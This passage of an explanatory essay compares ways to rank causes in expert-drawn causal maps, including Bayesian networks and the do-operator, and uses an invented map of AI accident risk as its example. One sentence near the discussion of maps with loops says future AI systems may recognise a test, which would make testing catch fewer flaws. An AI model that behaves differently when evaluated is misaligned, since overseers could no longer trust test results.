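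A more basic problem is that the ranking may never settle. Settanni and colleagues point out that MICMAC's users assume without proof that it will. If accidents had no effect on oversight, the example map would have no loops and no path longer than four arrows, so the fifth power would contain only zeros. If oversight affected testing but not race pressure, the map would have a single loop and the ranking would repeat every four powers. Testing would lead alone at the first power, and all five factors would tie at the fourth. DEMATEL avoids both failures in these two cases because it divides the matrix by its largest row sum, and the sum of the powers still has a definite value.

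To make the scores less arbitrary, Villacorta, Masegosa and colleagues (2014) developed a fuzzy version of MICMAC, in which experts answer in words and the analyst treats each word as a range of numbers. A range is closer than a single number to what an expert means by "strong", although someone still has to choose the ranges. Settanni and colleagues also note that, under some rules for combining fuzzy tables, a table's powers can swing back and forth instead of settling.

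Defenders of MICMAC mostly reply that critics expect the wrong thing from it. *La caja de herramientas de la prospectiva estratégica*, a Spanish-language handbook that Godet wrote with colleagues, advises readers never to take the results literally. It says that a MICMAC chart has no single official reading, that both the scores and the results show how the group sees the system, and that the exercise is meant to make the group think. It estimates that about 80% of the results confirm what people already believed, and considers the rest valuable because they are surprising.

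A surprising rank can come from an indirect path the group had overlooked, or from the arithmetic. The group can usually tell which by tracing the arrows behind it, as with the high rank of accidents in the example map. But people who use the method this way cannot also cite the ranking as evidence that a factor is a leverage point. Many users skip the discussion. According to the handbook, people often apply structural analysis mechanically, at the expense of thought, and Settanni and colleagues found that much of the recent literature follows a template and rarely examines the calculations.

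## How does an expert-built Bayesian network rank factors?

A Bayesian network ranks factors by how much they change the probability of the outcome. The other two methods don't use probabilities. To calculate the outcome's probability, the network needs the experts to supply other probabilities and draw a map without loops.

### A table for each factor

Each factor's table gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its direct causes' values. A factor without causes needs only one set of probabilities.

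Removing the arrow from serious accidents to public oversight breaks both loops in the example map, which then starts with oversight and ends with accidents. Suppose each factor has two possible values and experts give these probabilities for a single year. The numbers are invented, as the scores were.

| Factor | Situation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong oversight | (no causes) | 0.3 |
| High race pressure | Strong oversight | 0.4 |
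| | Weak oversight | 0.9 |
| Thorough testing | Low race pressure, strong oversight | 0.9 |
| | Low race pressure, weak oversight | 0.6 |
| | High race pressure, strong oversight | 0.6 |
| | High race pressure, weak oversight | 0.3 |
| Undetected flaws | Thorough testing | 0.1 |
| | Poor testing | 0.5 |
| Serious accident | Undetected flaws | 0.3 |
| | No undetected flaws | 0.05 |

To find the probability that all five factors take particular values, the analyst takes one entry from each table and multiplies them:

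P(*O*, *R*, *T*, *F*, *A*) = P(*O*) · P(*R* | *O*) · P(*T* | *R*, *O*) · P(*F* | *T*) · P(*A* | *F*)

The letters stand for oversight, race pressure, testing, flaws and accidents, and the vertical bar means "given". For example, the probability of strong oversight, high race pressure, thorough testing, no flaws and no accident is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.06.

The overall chance of an accident is the sum of the probabilities of every combination that includes one, but it is quicker to calculate it by following the arrows. Testing is thorough with probability 0.78 under strong oversight and 0.33 under weak oversight, which gives a weighted average of 0.465. The probability of flaws is then 0.465 × 0.1 + 0.535 × 0.5 = 0.314, and the probability of an accident is 0.314 × 0.3 + 0.686 × 0.05 = 0.1285, or about 13%.

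The multiplication is valid only if each factor depends on earlier factors through its direct causes alone. In the example map, once you know whether there are undetected flaws, you learn nothing more about accidents from how thorough the testing was. If good testers were also quicker to stop an accident once it began, that would be false, and the map would need another arrow. *Practical Issues in Constructing a Bayes' Belief Network* (Henrion, 2013) describes a network of about 30 factors for diagnosing root disease in apple trees. The first draft broke this rule by linking cold stress in an orchard and reports of cold stress in the region only to the weather records. The expert, a plant pathologist, realised that the two were connected in another way, and adding a factor for actual cold stress in the region fixed the problem.

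The network builds its answer from many small judgements, so it can contradict an expert's overall judgement. The pathologist thought that treating trees with a fungicide was worth considerably more than the network implied, but he accepted its answer after going through its reasoning in detail. The exercise was useful because it revealed that his judgements were inconsistent with each other, but it did not test whether the network's answer holds in an orchard.

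### How many probabilities the experts must give

The example network needs 11 probabilities, whereas listing the probability of every combination directly would take 31. The saving comes from the missing arrows, and it shrinks quickly when a factor has many causes. If a factor has *s* possible values and its *n* causes have *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ values, its table needs

*N* = (*s*₁ · *s*₂ · … · *s*ₙ) · (*s* − 1)

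probabilities. A yes/no factor with ten yes/no causes needs 1,024. Experts who want a five-point scale from "very low" to "very high" need 100 for a factor with only two causes.

Getting the probabilities is usually the hardest part of building a network in real projects. *Probabilities for a probabilistic network* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2002) describes a network for choosing treatments for oesophageal cancer, with more than 70 factors and over 4,000 probabilities. Two cancer specialists settled the map in 11 interviews. The researchers then looked for the probabilities in patient records and medical papers, but found hardly any they could use. Many papers gave a probability in the wrong direction, such as the share of patients who smoke instead of the chance that a smoker develops the disease. The specialists had to supply the numbers themselves, and standard methods of questioning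 them took too long.

The researchers therefore wrote out each question in words and had the specialists mark their answers on a scale labelled with both words and numbers. This produced more than 150 probabilities an hour, so the main part of the network, which needed about 1,000, would take about seven hours. That part later matched the recorded cancer stage for 85% of the patients the researchers checked. The estimates were usable despite the speed, but the specialists had treated many such patients, and nobody has comparable experience of AI catastrophes.

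Bayesian networks in other fields also commonly rely on experts. Drury, Barons and Smith (2025), in *Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation*, cite a review of environmental risk networks. Of the 69 networks in the review that stated their sources, 18 used expert judgement alone and 41 combined it with data.

### Noisy-OR

A noisy-OR table needs only one probability per cause. It assumes that each cause, when present, has its own separate chance of producing the effect, so the effect fails to occur only if every cause that is present fails to produce it:

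P(effect) = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities for the causes that are present. Analysts usually add a base rate for causes that the map leaves out. With a base rate, a factor with ten yes/no causes needs 11 probabilities instead of 1,024.

In Henrion's apple network, late pruning, late fertilising and a warm autumn can each make a tree keep growing too late in the season. The expert had originally given the probability of late growth for each of the eight combinations of these causes. Noisy-OR needed only four of those probabilities and nearly reproduced the rest. For example, it gave 0.91 for a tree with late pruning and a warm autumn, and the expert had given 0.9.

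Noisy-OR does less well on the example map. Poor testing has a probability of 0.1 with neither high race pressure nor weak oversight, and 0.4 with either one alone. From these, noisy-OR gives 0.6 for both together, but the table has 0.7. Using 0.6 would lower the chance of an accident from 0.1285 to 0.122 and leave the order of the factors the same.

The error could be larger where causes interact strongly. Developers under race pressure might cut testing drastically when oversight is weak and hardly at all when it is strong, and noisy-OR cannot represent this. In *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures* (2025), Drury, Barons and Smith argue that assuming causes act separately is usually too rigid to represent what experts believe about complex systems. They propose grouping causes that interact and assuming independence only between groups.

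A review of methods for shortening probability tables tested one version with separate causes and one with grouped causes on a factor whose full table was known. The factor was anxiety, in a heart-disease network built from about 205,000 Spanish health records, and its table had 24 probabilities. The version with separate causes used nine numbers to reproduce the table with an average error of about 0.023, while the version with grouped causes used 14 numbers and had an average error of about 0.015. These are best cases, because the researchers fitted the numbers to the known table, and experts filling in a new network have no such table.

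### Ranked nodes

Noisy-OR suits yes/no factors. For factors on a scale, such as "very low" to "very high", *Using Ranked Nodes to Model Qualitative Judgments in Bayesian Networks* (Fenton, Neil and Caballero) presents a different shortcut. The software places each scale on a line from 0 to 1 and treats the effect as a weighted average of its causes, with some spread around it. The experts choose a weight for each cause and the size of the spread. They can also replace the average with something closer to the minimum for cases such as testing, where good staff achieve little without enough effort.

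The method grew out of problems with tables that experts had filled in by hand. At a telecoms company, engineers discussed all 125 entries of a table that linked the effectiveness of testing to the quality of the staff and the testing process, but some of the results made no sense. With medium-quality staff, effectiveness was most likely to be high if the process was poor and only medium if the process was good. The ranked version needed only weights of 3 for staff and 1 for process, plus a spread.

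Ranked tables take much less time to build. Six experts had spent 12 hours together, or 72 person-hours, filling in by hand 81 of the 324 entries in a safety model's biggest table. Fenton and colleagues put the ranked version at six person-hours, and estimated reductions in time of 84% and 93% across two whole models. They acknowledge that comparing the ranked table with a hand-filled one was not a full validation, since the hand-filled table was not necessarily correct either. Fenton and Neil also worked for the company that sells the software.

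The shortcut also affects the ranking. An expert who gives staff three times the weight of the process has already decided which matters more for testing, so the network's ranking of those two factors repeats the expert's opinion. The network adds something new when it combines such judgements along several paths.

### Swings and tornado charts

An analyst can rank the factors by setting each one to its worse value, then its better value, and seeing how much the chance of an accident changes. Ezawa (2013), in *Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams*, calls a measure of this kind outcome sensitivity, which is the largest expected result minus the smallest across all of one factor's values.

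| Factor | Accident chance, worse value | Accident chance, better value | Swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected flaws | 0.300 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| Testing | 0.175 | 0.075 | 0.100 |
| Public oversight | 0.142 | 0.097 | 0.045 |
| Race pressure | 0.136 | 0.106 | 0.030 |

This is the same order as in the fuzzy map, again because effects weaken along a chain. Henrion shows that the swing for a whole chain is the product of the swings on each arrow. Thorough testing lowers the chance of flaws by 0.4, and flaws raise the chance of an accident by 0.25, so testing has a swing of 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10.

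A tornado chart displays swings as horizontal bars, with the widest at the top. GoldSim's *Sensitivity Analysis*, a documentation page for simulation software, describes the usual procedure, which varies one input while holding the others at central values. In the example network, holding all the other factors fixed would give a swing of zero for everything except flaws, because the other factors affect accidents only by changing flaws. So the factors further along the path have to be allowed to change.

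The width of a bar also depends on how far the analyst moves the factor. In the table above, each factor moves from one extreme to the other, which may be impossible in practice. Suppose a regulator could raise the probability of strong oversight from 0.3 to 0.9, but could directly raise the probability of thorough testing only from 0.465 to 0.6. Oversight would then cut the chance of an accident by 0.027 and testing by 0.0135, so oversight would be the better leverage point despite its smaller swing in the table. Standard rankings don't account for this unless someone asks the experts how far each factor can move.

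Analysts also vary the entries in the tables to see which numbers matter most. *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks* (Renooij, 2001) describes projects that begin with rough numbers, vary them, and refine only the ones that affect the result. In the example network, the most influential entry is the 0.05 chance of an accident without undetected flaws. If it were 0.10, the overall chance of an accident would rise from 0.1285 to about 0.163, a bigger change than the full swing for race pressure. That entry covers every cause of accidents that the map leaves out, and the experts have probably thought least about those causes.

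Varying entries one at a time can mislead. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks* (2024) compared this approach with one that accounts for all the uncertain entries together, using a network about COVID measures. The two rankings agreed only moderately, with rank correlations of about 0.5, where 1 would mean the same order. The entry ranked second by the one-at-a-time method turned out to have almost no influence.

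### Mutual information and shares of variance

Many software packages rank factors by mutual information, which measures how much learning one factor's value reduces uncertainty about another. The researchers behind *Where the Bee Sucks* (2022), a network for policies to protect pollinators, used it to list the factors with the most bearing on bee numbers, and note that experts can compare such a list with what they expected. The formula is

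*I*(*X*; *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*)

where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about the outcome *X*, in bits, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the average uncertainty that remains after someone learns the value of factor *Y*. A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of one bit. In the example network, whether an accident happens has an uncertainty of 0.553 bits. Learning about flaws removes 0.080 of them, testing 0.017, oversight 0.0029 and race pressure 0.0028.

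Oversight's swing was 1.5 times that of race pressure, but the two have almost the same mutual information. Mutual information measures what people learn by observing a factor, which can differ from what happens when they set it. Someone who observes high race pressure also has reason to suspect weak oversight, so the mutual information for race pressure includes some of the effect of oversight.

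Mutual information also depends on how often a factor varies. If strong oversight had a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.3, its swing would still be 0.045, but its mutual information would fall by more than 90%. A policy that nobody has tried would score close to zero however well it might work, which is a serious drawback when looking for leverage points.

Sobol indices have the same drawback. A first-order Sobol index is the share of the outcome's variance that one factor explains by itself. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used it to rank factors in a network learned from data. In the example network, the shares are 12% for flaws, 2.2% for testing and about 0.4% each for oversight and race pressure. Indices for single factors can also miss effects that appear only when several factors change together. *Global sensitivity analysis in probabilistic graphical models* (2021)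 found that much of the effect came from such interactions in a 24-factor network about damage to concrete beams.

### Value of information and value of control

Some rankings depend on a particular decision. A factor's value of information is how much better that decision would turn out, on average, if the decision-maker first learned the factor's value. Ezawa contrasts this with the value of control, the gain from being able to choose the factor's value.

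In his example, a spacecraft can go to Mars or Venus, with a 60% chance of success at either. Success is worth 50 on Mars and 100 on Venus, and failure is worth 10 on Mars and −10 on Venus. Venus is the better choice, with an average of 56. Someone who knew in advance whether the mission would succeed would choose Mars if it was going to fail and would average 64, so the information is worth 8. Someone who could guarantee success would get 100, so control is worth 44.

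For the example map, suppose that an accident would cause a loss of 100 and that a regulator can rule one out by delaying a release, at a loss of 10. Without further information, the regulator should delay, since releasing has an expected loss of 12.85. If the regulator learned that there were no flaws, it should release instead, because the expected loss would then be 5, which is 5 less than delaying. Flaws are absent with probability 0.686, so finding out whether there are flaws is worth 0.686 × 5 = 3.43.

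| Factor | Swing | Mutual information (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undetected flaws | 0.250 | 0.080 | 3.43 |
| Testing | 0.100 | 0.017 | 1.16 |
| Public oversight | 0.045 | 0.0029 | 0.09 |
| Race pressure | 0.030 | 0.0028 | 0.17 |

Race pressure now ranks above oversight. If a delay cost 20 instead of 10, the regulator would release unless it knew of flaws, and information about the other three factors would have no value. The value of information therefore ranks factors by how useful it is to investigate them before a particular decision. This helps with planning research or inspections, but people looking for a leverage point need something closer to the value of control.

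Flaws and testing stay in first and second place however large the loss from delay, apart from ties. Poh and Horvitz (2013) prove in *A Graph-Theoretic Analysis of Information Value* that if one factor affects the result only through another, information about the first can never be worth more than information about the second. The proof assumes that the decision does not change either factor. The arrows alone are enough for the theorem to rank testing above oversight and race pressure, but not to order those two, because oversight also affects testing directly.

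### What the missing loop costs

Removing the arrow from accidents to oversight made the calculation possible, but it also fixed the probability of strong oversight at 0.3 regardless of what happens. The network therefore lacks the feedback that weakened the effect of race pressure in the fuzzy map, and an accident this year doesn't affect next year's rules. Osoba and Kosko's objection that Bayesian networks ignore feedback is fair for a network of this kind.

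The usual remedy for feedback loops is a dynamic Bayesian network, which has a separate copy of every factor for each period. The arrow then goes from this year's accidents to next year's oversight, so no path returns to its starting point. *A Structurally and Temporally Extended Bayesian Belief Network Model* (2013) gives the example of glucose raising insulin, which then lowers glucose, and notes that the approach also works for feedback that never reaches a steady state.

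Suppose strong oversight has a probability of 0.8 in the year after an accident and 0.3 otherwise. An accident would then lower the chance of another one the next year from 0.1285 to 0.106. Over many years the average chance settles at about 0.126, slightly lower than without feedback. Adding this feedback takes only one extra probability. If oversight also tends to persist, as laws do, next year's oversight depends on this year's too, and the experts have to give four probabilities for it instead of the one needed without feedback.

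Unrolling a network over time recovers only part of what the loop represented. *Gene regulatory network inference*, a 2018 survey, notes that unrolling forces every process onto roughly the same time-scale. Race pressure between AI developers can change within weeks of a rival's release, while a new law may take years, so yearly steps are too coarse for race pressure and weekly steps would require a great many copies of the variable for the law. The usual form of the method also applies the same probability tables in every period, which for AI means assuming that thorough testing will catch flaws in future systems as often as it does in today's.

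## When does a high rank mean that changing the factor would work?

For a high rank to mean that changing the factor would work, the method must have measured the effect of changing it, and the map behind the ranking must be right. Researchers in formal causal inference have standard ways to examine both conditions. They name the intervention, state their assumptions, often as a causal map without loops, and then prove that they can calculate the intervention's effect from the data they have. None of the three ranking methods requires these steps.

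### Setting and observing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation, the do-operator, that distinguishes setting a factor from observing it. P(*A* | *R* = high) is the chance of an accident in a year when race pressure is high. P(*A* | do(*R* = high)) is the chance of an accident if someone intervenes to make race pressure high. To calculate the second, the analyst deletes every arrow into race pressure, because its usual causes no longer determine it, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

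In the example network, the only arrow into race pressure comes from oversight. The network's probability tables give these chances of an accident:

| | Strong oversight | Weak oversight |
|---|---|---|
| High race pressure | 0.115 | 0.145 |
| Low race pressure | 0.085 | 0.115 |

Observing high race pressure lowers the probability of strong oversight from 0.3 to 0.16. The chance of an accident is then 0.16 × 0.115 + 0.84 × 0.145 = 0.140. Someone who sets race pressure high learns nothing about oversight, which stays at 0.3, so the chance is 0.3 × 0.115 + 0.7 × 0.145 = 0.136. The general formula for setting is

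P(*A* | do(*R* = *r*)) = Σₒ P(*A* | *R* = *r*, *O* = *o*) · P(*O* = *o*)

With low race pressure, the chance of an accident is 0.093 if someone observes it and 0.106 if someone sets it. These are the differences between each factor's high and low values:

| Factor | Difference when observed | Difference when set |
|---|---|---|
| Race pressure | 0.047 | 0.030 |
| Public oversight | 0.045 | 0.045 |

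Race pressure ranks above oversight when people observe the factors and below it when they set them. Oversight's figure is the same either way because nothing else in the network causes it. The swings calculated earlier for this network came from setting the factors. Bayesian network programs usually treat an entered value as an observation, so an analyst who made a tornado chart that way would rank race pressure above oversight.

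Clamping a factor in a fuzzy cognitive map corresponds to setting it, so fuzzy maps avoid this confusion. However, clamping a factor in a wrong map still gives a wrong answer.

### Why the direction of an arrow matters

Suppose that the arrow between oversight and race pressure points the other way, because companies in a close race lobby harder against regulation. An analyst can choose probabilities for the reversed network so that every combination of values is exactly as likely as before. The two networks then predict the same data but rank the factors differently. In the reversed network, setting race pressure changes the chance of an accident by 0.047, and setting oversight changes it by 0.030.

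Data on how these factors moved together could not show which of the two is the better lever, however long the record. Psychologists who estimate networks of symptoms from survey data have the same difficulty. *The Challenge of Generating Causal Hypotheses Using Network Models* (Ryan, Bringmann and Schuurman, 2022) describes the whole class of causal models that fit one such network equally well. The direction of causation has to come from an experiment, the order of events or knowledge of the mechanism. Experts can therefore supply information that correlations alone cannot, but a single wrong arrow can reverse the ranking.

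### Potential outcomes and identifiable effects

Statisticians and epidemiologists often describe effects without drawing a map. In the potential-outcomes approach, which *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* (Greenland, 2005) explains, the analyst picks a subject, such as a person or a country, lists two or more actions that somebody could have taken, and assumes that each would have led to a definite outcome. An effect is the difference between the outcomes of two actions. Smoking a pack a day causes lung cancer compared with not smoking, but prevents it compared with smoking two packs. Similarly, an arrow from testing to accidents is incomplete until someone specifies the two amounts of testing being compared.

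Only one of the actions can happen, so nobody observes an effect directly. Analysts have to estimate the missing outcome from other subjects or other times. They call an effect identifiable if the data and assumptions together allow only one value for it.

*Causal Inference* (2024), a textbook by the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins, gives three conditions for identifying causal effects from records instead of experiments, which Hernán and Robins call "often heroic". The treatment must be well defined and match something that happened in the data. The analyst must have measured enough factors that, within any group of subjects alike on those factors, those who received different treatments don't differ in other ways that affect the outcome. Each treatment must also have had some chance of occurring in every such group.

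For AI developers, the last condition could easily fail. If race pressure were high whenever oversight was weak, there would be no data on what happens when both are low. An expert can still supply the 0.115 for that cell of the table, and the network will then produce a ranking anyway. Trying to prove that the effect is identifiable would reveal that this number comes from judgement alone.

### Omitted common causes

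Confounding occurs when the cases an analyst compares also differ in something else that affects the outcome. In an example from Hernán and Robins, doctors give scarce donor hearts to the patients who need them most, so 69% of transplant recipients are in critical condition beforehand, compared with 43% of the other patients. A simple comparison of death rates would make transplants look worse than they are.

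AI developers may do something similar by testing the systems that worry them most. Suppose half of all systems are dangerous, and developers thoroughly test 80% of the dangerous ones and 20% of the others. The accident rates below are invented.

| | Thorough testing | Poor testing |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems | 30% | 40% |
| Other systems | 5% | 10% |
| All systems, as recorded | 25% | 16% |
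| All systems, if someone set the level of testing | 17.5% | 25% |

Testing reduces accidents in both more and less dangerous systems, but the records show more accidents among the thoroughly tested ones. An analyst who left out how dangerous each system was would give the arrow from testing to accidents the wrong sign. An expert who knows that companies test the more dangerous systems more thoroughly probably wouldn't make this mistake.

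Other common causes are harder to notice. Fast progress in AI capabilities might increase race pressure, because each release is worth more, and also make any remaining flaw more harmful. If a map left out capabilities progress, race pressure would appear to cause accidents that would happen anyway, so a policy that eased the race would achieve less than expected from the map.

Hernán and Robins explain that no test can rule out an omitted common cause, because it would require knowing what would have happened to untreated people if they had been treated, which nobody can observe. Measuring more factors makes it more plausible that no common cause is missing but never proves it. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* makes the same point about identifying assumptions in general, which researchers usually have to justify from theory and existing evidence. Randomly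 choosing who gets the treatment solves the problem, because no common cause can then influence the choice.

### Factors that nobody can set directly

Undetected flaws have the largest effect on accidents in the example network, but they result from other things developers do. Greenland criticises health researchers who rank problems by how much good removing them would do. He gives the example of a lifelong heavy smoker who develops lung cancer at 51 and dies of it at 54. If the smoker had never smoked, he might have lived decades longer, because his risk of heart disease would also have been lower. If chemotherapy had cured the cancer, he might soon have died of a heart attack. The number of years lost to lung cancer therefore depends on how the death would have been prevented.

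Undetected flaws could become rarer if developers tested for longer, built simpler systems, or released fewer of them. Each of these changes would also affect accidents in other ways. Greenland recommends estimating the effects of feasible actions, and warns that estimates of the effect of removing an outcome can divert money from problems that people know how to prevent. In the example network, removing all flaws would cut the chance of an accident by 0.0785. If the best available audit caught a third of them, it would cut the chance by about 0.026, slightly less than the 0.027 from making strong oversight more common in the earlier example.

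Hernán and the epidemiologist S. L. Taubman raised a related objection to studies of obesity. They argued that "the effect of obesity" is undefined until someone specifies the intervention, because diet and exercise can bring a person to the same weight but affect health differently. In the textbook's example, a man called Zeus gains 20 kilograms by age 40. If he gains the weight by exercising less, he has a fatal heart attack at 49, but if he gains it by eating more, he doesn't.

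In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl disagrees. He takes do(obesity) to mean an imaginary, minimal intervention that changes obesity and nothing else, so its effect doesn't depend on how a real person gained weight. He compares this with smoking, which he thinks no law can stop, although a law can stop cigarette advertising. Researchers still want to know the effect of smoking itself because it is much the same in every culture and because knowing it helps them judge many policies at once. If smoking did not cause cancer, neither a cigarette tax nor a school campaign against smoking would reduce cancer rates.

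Other epidemiologists have resisted the stricter requirement. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* argues that it would stop researchers from treating high blood pressure or high cholesterol as causes, and so break with the field's successful past.

Pearl's argument is a good reason to keep undetected flaws on the map. If these flaws had no effect on accidents, nobody would need to consider policies that work only by reducing flaws. But a large effect doesn't show that any such policy exists, so choosing a leverage point also requires answering Hernán's question about how someone would make the change.

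Race pressure is also vague, although it looks more like something a policy could change. It might mean the number of rivals, the time between their releases, or how hard investors push for growth. *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* describes a similar problem with income, where different definitions should be expected to give different effects, even in unbiased studies of the same people. Two experts who disagree about the strength of the arrow from race pressure to testing may therefore mean different things by race pressure.

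One way to test a factor like this is to change it in several different ways. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes the idea that if several weight-loss treatments work differently but improve health by similar amounts, the weight loss itself is probably responsible. If a licensing delay and an agreement between companies both eased race pressure and both led to more testing, we could be more confident in the arrow from race pressure to testing. Knaeble, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Consistency Assumption*, consider how conclusions change when a treatment has hidden versions, which is a way to account for differences between versions that can't be removed.

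Real policies also tend to change several factors at once. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright raised this as an objection to the do-operator, and Pearl replied that analysts can evaluate a combined intervention as long as the map describes everything it changes. Suppose a treaty eases race pressure, but governments then feel safe enough to relax oversight. In the example network, setting race pressure alone to low reduces the chance of an accident from 0.1285 to 0.106, while setting both factors to low reduces it to 0.115. The treaty would still achieve most of the reduction, but a map without oversight would not show the part lost when oversight is relaxed.

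Some causes may be beyond anybody's control for now. Greenland gives the example of earthquakes, which nobody can stop, although strict building codes reduce the damage. If no government can slow the race between AI developers, a map could still help by showing which actions make a race less dangerous, such as audits that continue regardless of what rivals do.

### Maps with loops

An analyst can handle a loop by giving each factor an equation and looking for values that satisfy all the equations at once. To set a factor, the analyst replaces its equation with a constant. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) shows when this is valid. The equations always have exactly one solution if there are no loops, but with loops they may have none or several. Setting a factor can also turn a model with one solution into a model with several.

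Suppose that each of two companies rushes its releases if the other does, unless a regulator forces both to wait. With the regulator in place, the map's equations have one solution, in which both companies wait. Without the regulator, they have two solutions, one in which both wait and one in which both rush. The equations don't determine which would happen, so they give no single value for the effect of removing the regulator. The map would need to include more, such as which company moves first.

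The steady-state equation for a loop can also have a solution that the real system would never reach. Suppose each trip around a loop between rival companies multiplies any change in their haste by 1.2. If an outside shock keeps adding 1 to their haste, it grows without limit. But the steady-state equation, *x* = 1 + 1.2*x*, has the solution *x* = −5, which would mean the shock made the companies much more patient. Running the map step by step, as people do with fuzzy cognitive maps, reveals the problem immediately.

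Naugle, Langarudi and Clancy (2023) give a stricter rule for loops in *What is System Dynamics Modeling?*. In system dynamics, the simulation method Forrester founded, every loop must include a stock, which is something that builds up or runs down over time, such as public trust or the number of trained inspectors. Otherwise a factor would need several values at the same moment. A causal map with no stocks or delays doesn't show when an effect arrives, which matters when choosing a policy.

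The feedback loop reduces the effect of race pressure from 0.32 to 0.27 in the fuzzy version of the example map, but it reduces the long-run effect only from 0.030 to 0.0296 in the yearly Bayesian network. The reductions differ because the two sets of invented numbers give the loop different strengths. Analysts can't tell in advance whether they can safely ignore a loop, so they need to calculate the effect with and without it.

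Advocates of maps with loops still have to show that the arrows are right. Naugle and colleagues admit that their field has put too little effort into this, and that one standard approach relies on experts judging whether the equations look reasonable. They also warn that the causes of a system's behaviour may change over time. This is especially worrying for AI, because an arrow from testing to undetected flaws that was accurate for last year's systems may be too strong for systems that can recognise a test.

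### Effects and costs

Accurate estimates of each factor's effect are not enough to identify the best factor to change, because some cost more to change than others. In the earlier example, a regulator could cut the chance of an accident by 0.027 through oversight or by 0.0135 through testing. Suppose the oversight programme costs 2 and the testing rule costs 0.5, in the same units as the loss from an accident.

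| Loss from an accident | Net gain from oversight | Net gain from testing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 200 | 3.40 | 2.20 |

The testing rule is the better choice if an accident would cause a loss of 100, although its effect is half as large as that of oversight, but oversight is better if the loss would be 200. As the loss grows, costs matter less and the order gets closer to a ranking by achievable effect. People who can't afford every option might therefore reasonably care more about effects than costs when trying to prevent a catastrophe.

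Ranking factors by their effect on a single outcome also leaves out the other benefits and drawbacks of changing them. Greenland points out that even a partial reduction in smoking prevents heart disease as well as lung cancer, while a better treatment for lung cancer helps only with that disease. Less intense competition between AI developers might likewise improve their security as well as their testing, and a testing rule might delay useful products.

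### Centrality as a substitute

Counting a factor's connections is much easier than estimating its effects, so it would be useful to know whether central factors tend to be the influential ones. In 2019, two researchers tested this by simulation. They generated random loop-free maps, both sparse and dense, with 10 to 50 factors and four common network shapes, and repeated each setting 500 times. They gave the arrows random strengths, simulated 5,000 observations from each map, and used them to estimate a network of undirected links, as psychologists often do. Then they compared each factor's centrality in that network with its causal effect in the original map.

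Across the network shapes, the average rank correlation was between 0.3 and 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings), and individual results varied widely. For maps with 30 factors or more, the correlation fell as the number of links increased and eventually became negative. In most settings, the most central factor was no more likely than a randomly chosen one to have the largest effect.

Eigenvector centrality, which ranks a factor higher when it is linked to other well-connected factors, did much better. It follows the same idea as MICMAC's indirect paths. But causal maps with signs often contain both positive and negative effects, and the advantage largely disappeared when the researchers made the two about equally common by drawing arrow strengths from a distribution centred on zero.

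The simulation probably understates how well expert-drawn maps identify leverage points. Much of the loss in accuracy came from ignoring the arrows' directions, which expert-drawn maps keep. Without them, a factor that many others affect looks the same as one that affects many others. The simulation also measured each factor's effect on the whole system rather than on one outcome. Still, counting arrows can mislead even when the directions are right, as it did for undetected flaws in the example map.

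### What formal causal inference cannot supply

Formal causal inference has weaknesses as a guide to AI risk too. It starts from assumptions, and when these take the form of a map, an expert usually draws it. The do-operator gives a precise answer even when the map is wrong.

The methods for estimating effects also need data in which the intervention occurred. Hernán and Robins describe a study of heart transplants by surgeons who have done at least ten in the past five years. If every surgeon in the records has done between five and nine, defining the treatment clearly doesn't help unless experts assume that the extra experience makes no difference. There are no records of a worldwide AI licensing system or a catastrophe of any kind, so every estimate depends on a similar assumption.

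Osoba and Kosko's objection that loop-free maps leave out feedback applies here too. The theory of models with loops partly answers it by showing that the do-operator doesn't require a loop-free map. But models with loops are harder to work with, as Bongers and colleagues acknowledge, and most standard results apply only to loop-free maps.

Hernán and Robins advise researchers who can't run an experiment to describe the one they would have liked to run, which they call the target trial. Map-makers can do the same. For the arrow from oversight to accidents, the trial might randomly assign half of all companies to an outside audit before each release and count serious incidents over the following two years. Even if nobody ever runs it, describing it forces the group to say what "more oversight" means, who would be subject to it, and when the effect should appear. A group that can't describe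 a trial for its top-ranked factor has not yet identified a leverage point.

### Testing a drawn map against data

Analysts can sometimes test a loop-free map without an experiment. The map implies that certain factors are unrelated once others are known, and data can contradict this. The example network has five such implications. Once the thoroughness of testing is known, flaws should be unrelated to oversight and race pressure. Once flaws are known, accidents should be unrelated to testing, oversight and race pressure.

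Statistical tests sometimes give wrong results, and real data rarely fit any map perfectly, so it is hard to decide how many contradictions are too many. In *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test*, Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) compare the map with shuffled versions of itself. They keep the arrows where they are, reassign the factors' names at random many times, and count the contradictions each time. If more than 5% of the shuffled maps have as few contradictions as the original or fewer, they consider the original falsified.

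They tried this on three sets of real data for which researchers had an accepted map: signalling molecules in human immune cells, the fuel consumption of cars, and delays in a cloud computing service. The data contradicted 8%, 50% and 22% of the patterns that the maps implied. An analyst who tolerated only the 5% expected from chance would have rejected all three maps, but each fit the data significantly better than its shuffled versions.

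Eulig and colleagues also simulated experts who knew the true arrows among some of the factors and guessed the rest. On the real data, the test rejected the maps of experts who knew the arrows among 80% of the factors or fewer. The researchers conclude that doing better than random is a surprisingly high bar. Real experts don't guess at random about what they don't know, so the results are weak evidence of how often their maps would fail. A map that passes may still be wrong, because other maps may fit the data just as well.

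The method's second check is whether the data could falsify a map at all. If many of the shuffled maps imply the same patterns as the original, passing the test means little. In the example network, 2 of the 120 possible shuffles (1.7%) imply the same patterns, which is low enough for a test at the 5% level. One is the original order and the other swaps oversight and race pressure, so this test cannot show which of those two causes the other.

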